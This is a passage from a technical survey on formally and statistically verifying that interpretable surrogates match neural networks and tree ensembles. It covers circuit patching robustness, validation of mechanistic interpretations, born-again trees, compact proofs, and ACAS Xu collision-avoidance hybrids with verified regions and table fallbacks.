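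### Values for the components left out

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's results depended heavily on patching, the choice of values for the components a circuit leaves out. The same problem arises in a network simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a network adds the outputs of two components, A and B, where A outputs x₁ and B outputs x₂. In the declared domain, x₂ always lies between 4.9 and 5.1. The circuit keeps only A, and the claim is that it matches the network to within 0.15 across the domain. With the inputs, circuit and tolerance fixed, whether the claim is true depends on the value given to B. If B is held at its average of 5, the error is at most 0.1 and the claim is true. If B is held at 0, the error is about 5 and the claim is false. If B may take any value it has on other inputs in the domain, the error can reach 0.2 and the claim is also false.

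A claim about a circuit therefore needs a second declared domain, the set of values that the missing components may take. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if it stays within δ of the network on the chosen images when the missing components are set to the values they take on any input z in a stated region. To check this, they give the chosen image to the circuit and z to a full copy of the network, then copy the missing components' values from the full network into the circuit. The verifier searches over all z in the region.

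They then tested circuits found with the two usual choices, zero and the component's average over 100 training images. z again ranged over a set of small balls, mostly somewhat larger than before. Between 38% (GTSRB) and 58% (MNIST) of the circuits found with zeros held for all the permitted values, as did between 33% (CIFAR-10) and 63% (TaxiNet) of those found with averages. The CIFAR-10 figures exclude the 31% of cases in which the check ran out of time. The proven circuits were about the same size as the others, and smaller on MNIST, at 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros. On CIFAR-10, however, all three methods kept about 65 of the 72 filters, which barely simplifies the network. The proven version took 90 minutes there.

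These proofs are also limited because the permitted values come from images almost identical to the chosen one. That range might not include zero or the average over varied images, which are the usual choices, so a circuit proven for it could fail with either.

For a safety argument about outputs, one fixed choice of values for the missing components is enough if the makers declare it. The circuit is then a definite function, to which the proof applies. A claim that the missing components do not matter to the behaviour requires a range of values, because it is about what happens when those components change.

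### Both domains at once

Input robustness is defined for fixed patching values, and patching robustness for fixed inputs. In a further experiment on MNIST, Hadad and colleagues required the circuit to agree with the network while the inputs and patching values both varied, within radii of 0.01 and 0.012 respectively.

It might seem that adding components to a faithful circuit could only bring it closer to the network, but this is not always true. One of the paper's examples computes

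ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x,

with a separate component for each term. The third component alone gives the right answer, x. If a circuit also includes the first component while the second stays at zero, it returns 2x for positive x. An engineer who enlarges a proven circuit to be cautious therefore has to prove it again.

Hadad and colleagues prove that enlarging a circuit is safe under two conditions. The patching region must contain the input region, and if component values are taken from different inputs in the patching region, some single input in that region must produce the same combination. The second condition is demanding, and the example fails it because the first two components always have equal values, so taking them from different inputs gives a combination that the network never produces. When both conditions hold, the one-at-a-time search also returns a circuit from which no component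 or group of components can be removed.

In one run of this experiment, a search removed every neuron because the empty circuit met the criterion. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case. A certificate can therefore be valid without explaining anything, as with the constant function to which Ecertify assigns a box.

### Inputs that the proof leaves out

The balls are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so a GTSRB ball with a radius of 0.001 contains no 8-bit image except the one at its centre. The CIFAR-10 radius lets each pixel change by up to three levels. A second photograph of the same traffic sign, another person's handwritten 7, and the original image made 5% brighter would all fall outside the balls.

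Each circuit is also specific to its own three images, so the MNIST experiment produced 100 circuits rather than a single surrogate for the network. Hardly any new image would fall inside the domain, so the first term of the three-part risk bound is close to 1, and the bound gives almost no information about the network in use.

A larger radius would help only if the circuit stayed simple. On MNIST, the average proven circuit grew from 14.5 of 34 neurons at a radius of 0.005 to 28.8 at 0.05, where none of the sampled circuits held. On TaxiNet, the average proven circuit reached 7.9 of 8 filters at a radius of 0.01. As the region grows, the proven circuit approaches the whole network, which trivially matches itself on every input and so explains nothing. Part of this growth may come from the verifier's limits, because a component stays in the circuit whenever the verifier fails to finish the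 proof needed to remove it.

Computing time also restricts the method. Verifying networks of this kind is NP-hard, and the stacked model is larger than the original. The search needs at least one query per component, each with a 45-second limit. The CIFAR-10 runs averaged about 41 seconds per filter, so many queries probably came close to it. According to Hadad and colleagues, the best verifiers can handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. The method therefore can't yet handle most circuits found in language models.

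*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the circuit a discovery method finds stays stable when the dataset varies. A stable circuit can still fail to match the network, so this guarantee does not replace a proof that they match. The paper also limits its guarantee to a specific threat model and concept dataset.

### Axioms that hold with a stated probability

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, take a statistical approach. Their surrogate is a readable program, divided into the same number of steps as the network. One function translates the network's internal numbers into the program's symbols after each step, and another translates them back. The program is a valid interpretation if it meets four axioms:

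- Run from the start through any step, the program reaches the same symbols as the network.
- Given the network's own state before a step, the program's version of that step produces the same symbols.
- Replacing all of the network's steps up to any point with the program's leaves the network's output unchanged.
- Replacing any single step leaves the network's output unchanged.

Palumbo and colleagues ask only that each of these equalities hold with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution, because they consider requiring them to hold for every input "much too strong in practice". They count the failures on test inputs and report an upper limit on ε with 95% confidence.

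The axioms about single steps do not imply the axioms about several steps together. If each step fails on at most 1% of inputs, ten steps in a row can fail on as many as 10%, and after 100 steps the bound reaches 100%, which makes it useless. For replacement, even this weak bound requires further assumptions. Errors compounded in the same way when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every layer of a language model.

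### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

The main test was a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each with two parts, such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". The network has to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. Palumbo and colleagues generated random problems with ten conditions and up to five variables, half of them solvable. The network answered 99.76% of its test problems correctly.

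The network's first layer collects the two parts of each condition in one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to different assignments among the 32 possible assignments of true and false to the five variables. If any of these neurons is active enough, the network answers that the problem is solvable. The program therefore reads the conditions, tries the assignments, and answers yes if one works.

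For the first step, the program's symbols matched the network's on every test problem, as long as "x₀ or x₁" counted as the same condition as "x₁ or x₀". About 80,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on ε at 0.0000374. When the order also had to match, ε rose to 0.849. A claim about internal steps therefore also depends on which internal states count as equal.

Palumbo and colleagues wrote two descriptions of the neurons. The simpler one lists, for each neuron, the assignments that activate it. The other uses small decision trees, which can also include assignments that make a neuron less active. Both columns below give upper limits at 95% confidence:

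| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Program and network differ in which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Program and network give different answers | 0.29% | 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the neurons better than the simple lists do, although neither describes them very accurately. The trees also make more than four times as many wrong predictions as the lists, so an engineer who needs a surrogate for the network's outputs would choose the lists, while one who wants mechanistic faithfulness would choose the trees.

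The values written back into the network also matter. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active when its value exceeds 0.5, but they set active neurons to 2 when the program replaces the real ones. Without this increase, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of the network's answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the decision trees.

They also applied the axioms to a known explanation of a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113. The explanation passed every check, with an upper bound on ε of 0.000335. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so they could have checked all of them instead of relying on a statistical bound. The match on internal steps depended on a lenient rule that treats two internal states as equal if they have the same effect later in the computation. When the second step's numbers had to match to one decimal place, the upper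 bound on ε was 1.

### Proof and probability under a shift

Hadad and colleagues' guarantee holds for each input in its region, whereas Palumbo and colleagues' is a rate over random problems from one generator and gives no assurance about any particular problem. Even with an overall disagreement rate of 0.29%, a kind of problem that makes up 1% of the test distribution could have a rate of up to 29%. If users sent mostly that kind, the 0.29% would no longer apply, although every problem would still have ten conditions and at most five variables.

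Palumbo and colleagues established one part of their explanation for every possible problem. A token's attention depends on the tokens and positions involved, so they could combine the lowest possible score for the expected target with the highest possible scores for everything else. They found that the second part of each condition always gives most of its attention to its own condition, except in the first condition, where the rest goes to an uninformative opening bracket. This result holds for any mix of problems, but it covers only attention weights in the first layer, and the 0.29% disagreement in final answers remains a statistical estimate. Some researchers have proved accuracy bounds for whole small models.

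A proof over a region is therefore better evidence for a safety argument whose inputs may shift, provided that the inputs stay inside the region. A monitor could check this by comparing each new image with the stored ones pixel by pixel, but with balls as small as those of Hadad and colleagues, it would reject almost every new image. The 2-SAT program covers everything that the generator produces, but a shift of 0.1 in total variation distance raises its limit on disagreement from 0.29% to about 10.3%.

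## Claims proven over the whole input space

The proofs by Hadad and colleagues cover regions so small that almost no new image falls inside them. For tree ensembles, which are sets of decision trees that vote on each prediction, researchers can prove that a surrogate matches the original model on every possible input, so the match holds under any distribution shift. Tree ensembles aren't neural networks, but they are also hard to interpret, and they provide the strongest case for a faithfulness claim with no restriction on the inputs.

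### One tree in place of a forest

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) build the smallest single decision tree that makes the same prediction as a given random forest on every input. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data.

The check is possible because every tree compares features with fixed thresholds. Suppose the trees in a bank's forest test only whether an applicant is over 30, whether she is over 50, and whether she earns more than $40,000. These thresholds divide all possible applicants into six cells, three age bands by two income bands. Everyone in a cell has the same test results and so receives the same votes. Six checks therefore cover every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the data.

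If feature j has hⱼ thresholds, the number of cells is

(h₁ + 1) × (h₂ + 1) × … × (h_p + 1).

With seven thresholds on each of ten features, there are about a billion cells. With 20 such features, there are about a billion billion.

The algorithm searches over boxes made of neighbouring cells. If every cell in a box has the same prediction, a single leaf is enough and the depth is 0. Otherwise the algorithm looks for the best threshold at which to cut the box in two:

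depth(box) = min over cuts of [1 + max(depth(first part), depth(second part))].

The algorithm stores each result for reuse and skips cuts that cannot improve on the best one so far. It can rule out many of these cuts without exploring them, because a part of a box never needs a deeper tree than the whole box.

Comparing two single trees is easy. Each leaf is a box, so the check only has to confirm that overlapping leaves make the same prediction, and two trees with eight leaves each have only 64 pairs of leaves to check. A forest of ten such trees can have up to a billion combinations of leaves, which is why checking a tree against a forest is NP-hard. In the experiments, computing time grew exponentially with the number of features and much more slowly with the number of trees. Computing time fell as the training data grew, because the trees then used fewer distinct thresholds.

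Vidal and colleagues tested forests of ten trees, each with at most eight leaves, on six datasets. The figures are averages over ten forests per dataset:

| Dataset | Features | Leaves in the forest | Fewest leaves in an exact tree | Leaves after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 9 | 61 | 890 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 12 | 47 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 17 | 47 | 39 | 16 |
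| Pulsar signals (HTRU2) | 8 | 43 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 54 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 7 | 56 | 215 | 22 |

Finding the shallowest exact tree took under 40 seconds on average for every dataset, while finding the one with the fewest leaves took up to 23 minutes.

On three datasets the exact tree is smaller than the forest, and on pulsar signals an engineer could read all of it. On breast cancer it has 890 leaves, and no exact tree can have fewer. A tree that size has little value as an explanation for people, but it is still useful for a safety argument because software can check each leaf and list every one with an unacceptable prediction.

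Many of the extra leaves cover combinations that never occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues therefore pruned the shallowest exact trees by removing every split that had no training example on one side. Average accuracy fell only from 80.4% to 80.3%, but the pruned tree no longer matches the forest everywhere. On breast cancer, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 94.6%, so the two models must disagree on at least 0.7% of the test cases.

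The pruned tree still matches the forest exactly on a smaller domain. Every remaining leaf contains a training example, and any input that reached that leaf before pruning still reaches it. The domain is therefore the union of the boxes that these leaves occupied in the unpruned tree. A team that keeps the unpruned tree can check whether a new input belongs to the domain and measure how much fresh data the domain covers.

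A faster method still produces an exactly matching tree, but not necessarily the smallest one. It samples 1,000 cells from a box. If they all have the same prediction, a solver either proves that the rest do too or finds an exception. The method took 0.28 seconds on average, compared with 234 seconds to find the tree with the fewest leaves, and its trees had about 20% more leaves. It also finished within a minute on a dataset with 50 features.

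*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes a related method by Emine and colleagues (2025), who keep some of the original trees and give them new weights. Their algorithm finds weights that reproduce the forest's predictions on a finite list of inputs, then searches for an input where the reweighted trees and the forest disagree. It adds that input to the list and repeats until the search proves that no disagreement remains. Akkerman and colleagues (2026) require agreement only on plausible inputs for which the original ensemble is confident, which allows a smaller ensemble. This excludes inputs where the vote is close, which may be the ones a safety engineer cares about most.

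For neural networks, the survey reports a more limited kind of exact simplification. Serra and colleagues use a solver to find ReLU units that are always active or always inactive, and the network can then be simplified without changing any prediction. The smaller network may be no easier to understand.

### When global explanations are easier to find

A claim about every input might seem harder to establish than a claim about one input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, show that this depends on the model. They study explanations that are sets of features. A set is sufficient for one input if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. It is globally sufficient if this holds for every input. For models with yes-or-no features, they ask how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient set of at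 most k features exists:

| Model | Sufficient for one input | Sufficient for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |

A problem that can be solved in polynomial time has an efficient algorithm. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have none, and that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are even harder.

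The global task is easier for trees and networks because it has only one minimal answer, the set of all features that can ever change the prediction. Every globally sufficient set must contain these features, and together they are always enough. An engineer can therefore find the minimal set by using a verifier to check one feature at a time. A single input, by contrast, may have exponentially many minimal sufficient sets. For example, suppose a model outputs the majority vote of three features. When all three are 1, any two of them guarantee the output, so that input has three minimal sets, while the only globally sufficient set contains all three features.

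Linear classifiers reverse the pattern, because the global question is harder than the local one. For a single input, each feature's contribution to the score is known, so a sufficient set of features can be found by fixing the largest contributions until the rest cannot change the result. Globally, a small weight can change the result only if some combination of the other weights brings the total close enough to the threshold. Finding such a combination is a version of subset-sum, a standard hard problem.

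An explanation that is easier to compute is not necessarily more informative. If every feature can change a network's prediction on at least one input, the only globally sufficient set is the set of all features.

Checking a surrogate against a neural network is also computationally hard, although these results don't establish how hard. A network can encode any logical formula, so proving that it matches even a surrogate that always answers "yes" can require proving that a formula is true under every assignment, which is coNP-complete. Computing an exact rate instead is no easier. Bassan and colleagues show that computing the exact share of inputs that keep a prediction, once some features are fixed, is #P-complete for networks, and researchers believe #P-complete problems are harder than coNP-complete ones. Sampling can estimate the share, with the limits described earlier.

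### Using the mechanism to shorten a proof

These are worst-case amounts of computation. If a particular network works in a simple way, someone who understands how it works may be able to prove a claim about its behavior on all inputs without trying each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on small transformers that find the largest of K numbers. Given 12, 49, 50 and 3, for example, the network should answer 50.

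In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer networks from different random seeds, each with a single attention head and no MLP. Average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

They studied one network in detail and confirmed that the others work in much the same way. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 50 gets about 77% of the attention split between 49 and 50. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, but only around one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

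Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem stating that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on its weights gives a lower bound on its accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for the particular network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Where the account of the mechanism leaves something unexplained, the calculation uses the value that would reduce accuracy most. A poor account therefore makes the bound weaker but still valid.

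The simplest proof runs the network on every sequence. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. It checks only sequences made from at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the sequence 12, 49, 50, 3, it checks sequences made from 50, 3 and 12, and others made from 50, 3 and 49, always ending in 3. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original sequence right.

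Still shorter proofs use the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of the number. They treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case within it. Some proofs also replace exact parts of the network with simpler approximations and bound the error. The averages over the 151 networks were:

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
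| Check sequences of at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them and approximate two parts of the network | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Group them, without the averaging step | 2 million | 34.9% |

The averaging step keeps the proof from combining two worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of the network contributes y to a score and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10. Moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums removes most of this error. Without this step, the proven accuracy is only slightly above the 26% that a network would get by always repeating the last number.

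Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variations on the grouped proof. At this size, the variations take similar numbers of operations, so a weaker bound often saves little work. The savings grow with the input space. For ten numbers between 0 and 127, checking three distinct numbers takes about 2 billion operations and proves a bound of 88.2%, while grouping takes about 17 million and proves a bound of 62.2%.

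Gross and colleagues also trained networks for K = 5, 10 and 20. With numbers from 0 to 63, they used the three-number check to prove average accuracies of 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% in under two minutes. Running every sequence for K = 20 would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which they estimate is 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### Errors with no known structure

The quality of the account affects the bound even when proof length stays the same. One simplification replaces all the attention scores with a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Networks closer to this pattern generally had tighter bounds. The relationship was clearest in one group of proofs, where closeness to the pattern explained 41% of the variation in the bound.

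The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Approximating their product leaves only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became useless.

If 100 steps each add an independent random error of +1 or −1, the total error is typically about 10 in size. A proof that uses no information about how the errors combine has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. If so, a longer proof may be the only way to get a useful bound.

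It is therefore an open question whether the approach can work on large models. Gross and colleagues present it mainly as a way to measure how good an interpretation is. They announced an extension to one-layer transformers that have an MLP and are trained on modular addition.

The proof bounds the network's accuracy directly and does not certify a surrogate, so nobody has to show that a readable program agrees with the network. A safety argument based on the proof therefore does not need to account for a surrogate's tolerance or disagreement rate, but the property being proven must be stated precisely. Many safety requirements are not as easy to state as "returns the largest number."

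An accuracy bound is also an average, and a bound of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences unproven. But the three-number check computes its bound by counting the sequences that the network is proven to answer correctly, so a team could use those sequences as a declared domain.

### Same outputs, different responses to changes

The single tree that replaces a forest matches it on every input, but it doesn't count votes as the forest does, so it doesn't show how the predictions would change if the bank removed one of the forest's trees.

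A toy experiment from 2026 showed the same limit in a neural network. The experimenters trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four inputs, and the network was small enough for them to list every circuit in it. Several circuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, so each was a perfect surrogate for the network's yes-or-no answers over the task's whole domain.

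The network also accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, so the experimenters added noise to the inputs and tried much larger values. These tests didn't settle which of the two leading circuits was better. When the experimenters retrained the network with almost no noise in its training data, different circuits did best on different tests.

The experimenters then changed values inside the original network and made the same changes in the circuits. When they set a shared unit to a value within its normal range, one of the two leading circuits matched the network's response slightly better than the other. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the units level off and the outputs stop changing. When they changed units that the circuits leave out, values in the normal range had little effect on the network's output, but extreme values changed it in ways that no circuit could reproduce.

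This last failure is weaker evidence against the circuits than it may seem. If a unit in the final hidden layer has any influence on the output, forcing it to a large enough value will change the answer, and ordinary inputs might never produce such a value. The difference between the leading circuits was also small, and the experimenters were not convinced that they had found the right one. Still, several circuits scored perfectly on every input in the task but responded differently to the same internal change, as in the toy network that copies one bit to two units.

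If a surrogate provably agrees with an unaltered network throughout the declared domain, a safety argument about the network's outputs does not depend on whether the two share a mechanism. The mechanism matters when engineers alter the network, when a hardware fault could change an internal value, or when a runtime monitor relies on what a particular unit is supposed to represent. The declared domain then has to include the internal changes as well as the inputs. For example, a team that plans to switch off a unit needs evidence of what happens when that unit is off, on the inputs that the edited network will receive.

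## Aircraft collision avoidance with a fallback outside the verified region

A proof that covers only some of a system's inputs can still support a safety argument if a safe fallback handles the rest. Engineers have worked out such a design for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In ACAS Xu the neural networks are themselves the surrogates, replacing a large table of decisions to save memory, but the same form of safety argument could also apply to an interpretable surrogate of a network.

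### Replacing a table with networks

Once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories on whether and how the aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The choice depends on the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

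Engineers calculated the expected cost of each advisory in advance for a grid of encounters and stored the results in tables, one for each previous advisory. ACAS Xu picks the advisory with the lowest expected cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table covers nearly 90 million encounters and takes up 944 MB, too much for typical onboard computers.

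*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers for neural networks, describes replacing the table with 45 small networks. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, concluded from simulations that such networks could replace the table without degrading performance. But as *Reluplex* points out, even 1.5 million simulated encounters cannot prove that a continuous network has no faults.

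High average agreement can also hide errors in the encounters that matter most. If 95% of states needed no turn, a network that was right on 98% of those and 60% of the others would still agree with the table 96% of the time. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables and found that they gave the right advisory in 92% to 99% of the states in which the table advises no turn, but in only 57% to 70% of those in which it advises one. The lower figures may be too pessimistic if the test included states that belong to other networks, since each network handles only one range of times to loss of separation.

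### Checking one box at a time

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, combined the networks with a small part of the table. They used the table's grid to cut the input space into boxes, each bounded by neighbouring grid values of distance, bearing and so on. With the time to loss of vertical separation fixed at zero, there are about 36.8 million boxes. They also fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes defined by distance, bearing and heading.

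For each box, a verifier compares the advisories that the network can give anywhere inside it with those that the table gives for it. The box passes if

advisories from the network ⊆ advisories from the table.

If the table gives weak left at some corners of a box and strong left at the others, the network may give either advisory anywhere in the box. A right-turn advisory at any point makes the box fail. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network must match it exactly to pass. The other boxes lie where the table's advisory changes, so the test allows some disagreement there.

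Damour and colleagues first used DeepPoly, a fast verifier that overestimates the range of a network's outputs, so it can prove that a box passes but not that one fails. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network design. Two exact solvers then worked on the undecided boxes for 48 to 63 hours. The difficult boxes were mainly those in which ACAS Xu orders a turn.

The system stores the table's advice for every box that fails. In flight, a check module tests whether the current encounter lies in one of these boxes. If it does, the system uses the stored advice; otherwise, it runs the network.

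The share of boxes that passed can be calculated from the memory needed to store the failed boxes, at 24 bytes each. For the original network design, Damour and colleagues report 974 kB, or about 40,000 failed boxes, so 87% passed. For their two preferred designs, they report about 4 kB each, so more than 99.9% passed. However, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, attribute 162 kB and 39 kB to the same study, which would give pass rates of 97.8% and 99.5%.

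The stored advice is tiny in both accounts, so the total size depends mainly on the networks. Christensen and colleagues report network sizes of 122 MB and 218 MB, 18 to 33 times smaller than a 4 GB table. Pagetti (2023), a co-author of the hybrid design, gives 3 MB for the original 45 networks, so the larger figures may reflect a different storage format or number of networks.

The verified region also covers only one pair of speeds and one value of the time to loss of separation, so it is narrower than the pass rates suggest. Damour and colleagues chose these speeds because they are the worst case "most of the time". A complete safety argument would require the same check for the other speeds, or a proof that the chosen pair is always the worst.

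### The premises of the safety argument

Let V be the set of encounters in boxes that passed. The argument that the system gives safe advice has four premises:

- **Agreement.** Everywhere in V, the network gives only advisories that the table allows for that box.
- **Membership.** The check module correctly determines whether an encounter is in V.
- **Fallback.** The advice used outside V is safe.
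- **Sensing.** The inputs correctly describe the real encounter.

The argument also assumes that the table's advice is safe inside V, since agreement with a dangerous table would be no protection.

If the agreement premise is false, the network can output a wrong turn in a box marked as verified, and the check module won't block it. The premise could be false if the verifier has a bug, or if the network on the aircraft differs from the verified one, perhaps because engineers rounded its parameters to save space. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore requires separate verification of the trained model and the installed one, as Christensen and colleagues explain.

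If the membership test is wrong, the system may run the network in a box where it is known to fail. The test is reliable in ACAS Xu because it only compares a few numbers with stored limits. But a module that searched only the list of failed boxes would send encounters beyond the table's ranges to the network, although nobody had verified the network there. The module therefore also has to check that every input lies within the ranges of the operational design domain.

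If the fallback premise is false, the system detects the difficult encounter but still gives bad advice. This is possible even though the table serves as the reference. Boniol and colleagues checked the tables against ten properties that *Reluplex* had proposed and partly verified on the networks. Four failed for at least one previous advisory. As Damour and colleagues had already objected, these properties have no explicit link to the aviation standard, so a violation isn't necessarily dangerous. Still, agreement with the tables doesn't guarantee good advice. And if two aircraft are already too close to manoeuvre, no advisory can prevent a collision.

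When the sensing premise is false, the system can give advice that doesn't fit the actual encounter, even if every other part works correctly. Suppose the intruder is on the left but the sensors place it on the right. The check module looks up the wrong box, and the system may turn the aircraft towards the intruder. No proof about the network or the table can prevent this, because sensing happens before either receives an input. Christensen and colleagues limit the problem by assuming that both aircraft carry equipment that broadcasts their positions, so an intruder without it is outside their operational design domain.

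The premises extend the earlier risk bound:

P(unsafe advice) ≤ P(x is in V and the network breaks the box rule)
  + P(x is in V and the table allows an unsafe advisory)
  + P(x is outside V and the fallback is unsafe)
  + P(the membership test is wrong)
  + P(the sensor data about the encounter are wrong).

With a fallback, an encounter outside V counts only if the fallback fails, instead of always counting in full. If 2% of encounters are outside V and the fallback is unsafe in one in a thousand of them, their contribution falls from 2% to 0.002%. As before, the 2% is a share of encounters met in flight, not of boxes.

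An unqualified claim that the networks match the table leaves the verified region V undefined. The check module then cannot check whether an encounter is inside V, so it cannot determine when to use the fallback. It could instead compare the network's outputs with the full table, but the aircraft would then need the gigabytes of storage that the networks were meant to save.

These premises cover one advisory at a time, but an encounter may involve many in succession. Where the table allows two advisories in a box, the network may choose the one that the table would not have chosen. The next decision then starts from a different previous advisory, so the two systems can go on to issue different advisories even though every box passed. Damour and colleagues planned for this by adding simulations that compare the hybrid system with the table over whole encounters. Their full assurance case,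 a structured argument like a safety case, has 120 elements. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, turned this kind of argument into patterns intended for a future industry standard.

To make the same kind of argument for an interpretable surrogate, engineers would show that it is safe throughout its declared domain, run the network inside that domain, and switch to a fallback outside it. They would usually have no ready-made fallback. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the surrogate has a "golden truth". The table gives an accepted answer for every encounter on the grid, and engineers can keep whatever part of it they need as the fallback. A network trained on photographs or text has no such table, and its runtime monitor would also have to recognise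 unfamiliar inputs from far more than a few numbers.

### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues built hybrids for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu. HCAS advises horizontal turns and VCAS advises climbs and descents. Instead of verifying boxes, they ran the networks on every grid point and stored the table's advisory wherever a network was wrong:

| System | Networks | Grid points per network | Points the networks got right | Size of networks | Size of stored advice |
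|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 40 | 53,792 | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS | 9 | 4,053,465 | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

The combined system is correct by construction at every grid point, however bad the network is. Lower network fidelity only makes the stored part larger. Christensen and colleagues argue that this approach meets several EASA objectives more fully than statistical tests could. For example, EASA asks for a limit on how much worse a network may do on new inputs than on its training data, and that difference is zero when the training data include every permitted input.

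However, every permitted input is a grid point, and real encounters fall between them. The system therefore rounds each encounter to the nearest grid point before it consults the stored advice or the network. If the 41 bearing values in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, and rounding can shift the intruder's apparent bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The original table-based versions interpolate between grid points, so the hybrid can give different advice there even though it matches the table at every grid point. The boxes used by Damour and colleagues cover the space between grid points, but with the looser rule for agreement. Christensen and colleagues leave an extension to continuous regions for future work.

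The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their hybrids, which take 4.76 MiB for HCAS and 222.83 MiB for VCAS, with the 4 GiB needed for a full ACAS X table, but HCAS and VCAS are much smaller systems. A plain list with one byte for the advisory at each grid point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the corresponding hybrid in each case. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the VCAS hybrid to about 20 MiB, and they caution that none of their sizes predict those of a full-scale system.

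### Running the readable model instead

Engineers can avoid the need for a fidelity claim by putting the interpretable model in charge and leaving the network out of the finished system. VIPER, a method introduced by Bastani and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, produces a decision tree for this purpose. It starts from a network that has learned by trial and error which action to take in each state of its environment. The method then repeats four steps:

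1. Run the current policy, which is the network at first and later the newest tree, and record the states it reaches.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the data so that states in which a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. Train a new decision tree on the result.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. The weight of a state s in the third step is

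V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total future reward expected if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the reward expected if the system takes action a first and then follows the network. In a collision-avoidance task, the weight would be near zero when the aircraft are far apart, because no single action would matter much. It would be large when one wrong turn could cause a collision. This addresses the weakness that Boniol and colleagues found in the networks, which were most accurate where the table advises no turn.

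Recording the tree's own runs also changes the training distribution. A tree that makes a mistake may reach states that the network would never enter, and VIPER collects the right actions for those states too.

The safety argument is shorter when the tree is deployed in place of the network, because engineers don't have to show that the two agree, and no module has to choose between the network and a fallback. Engineers still have to show that the tree's actions are safe throughout the operational design domain and that its sensors are correct. They also cannot reuse evidence about the network, such as its record in simulation, because the tree may perform worse.

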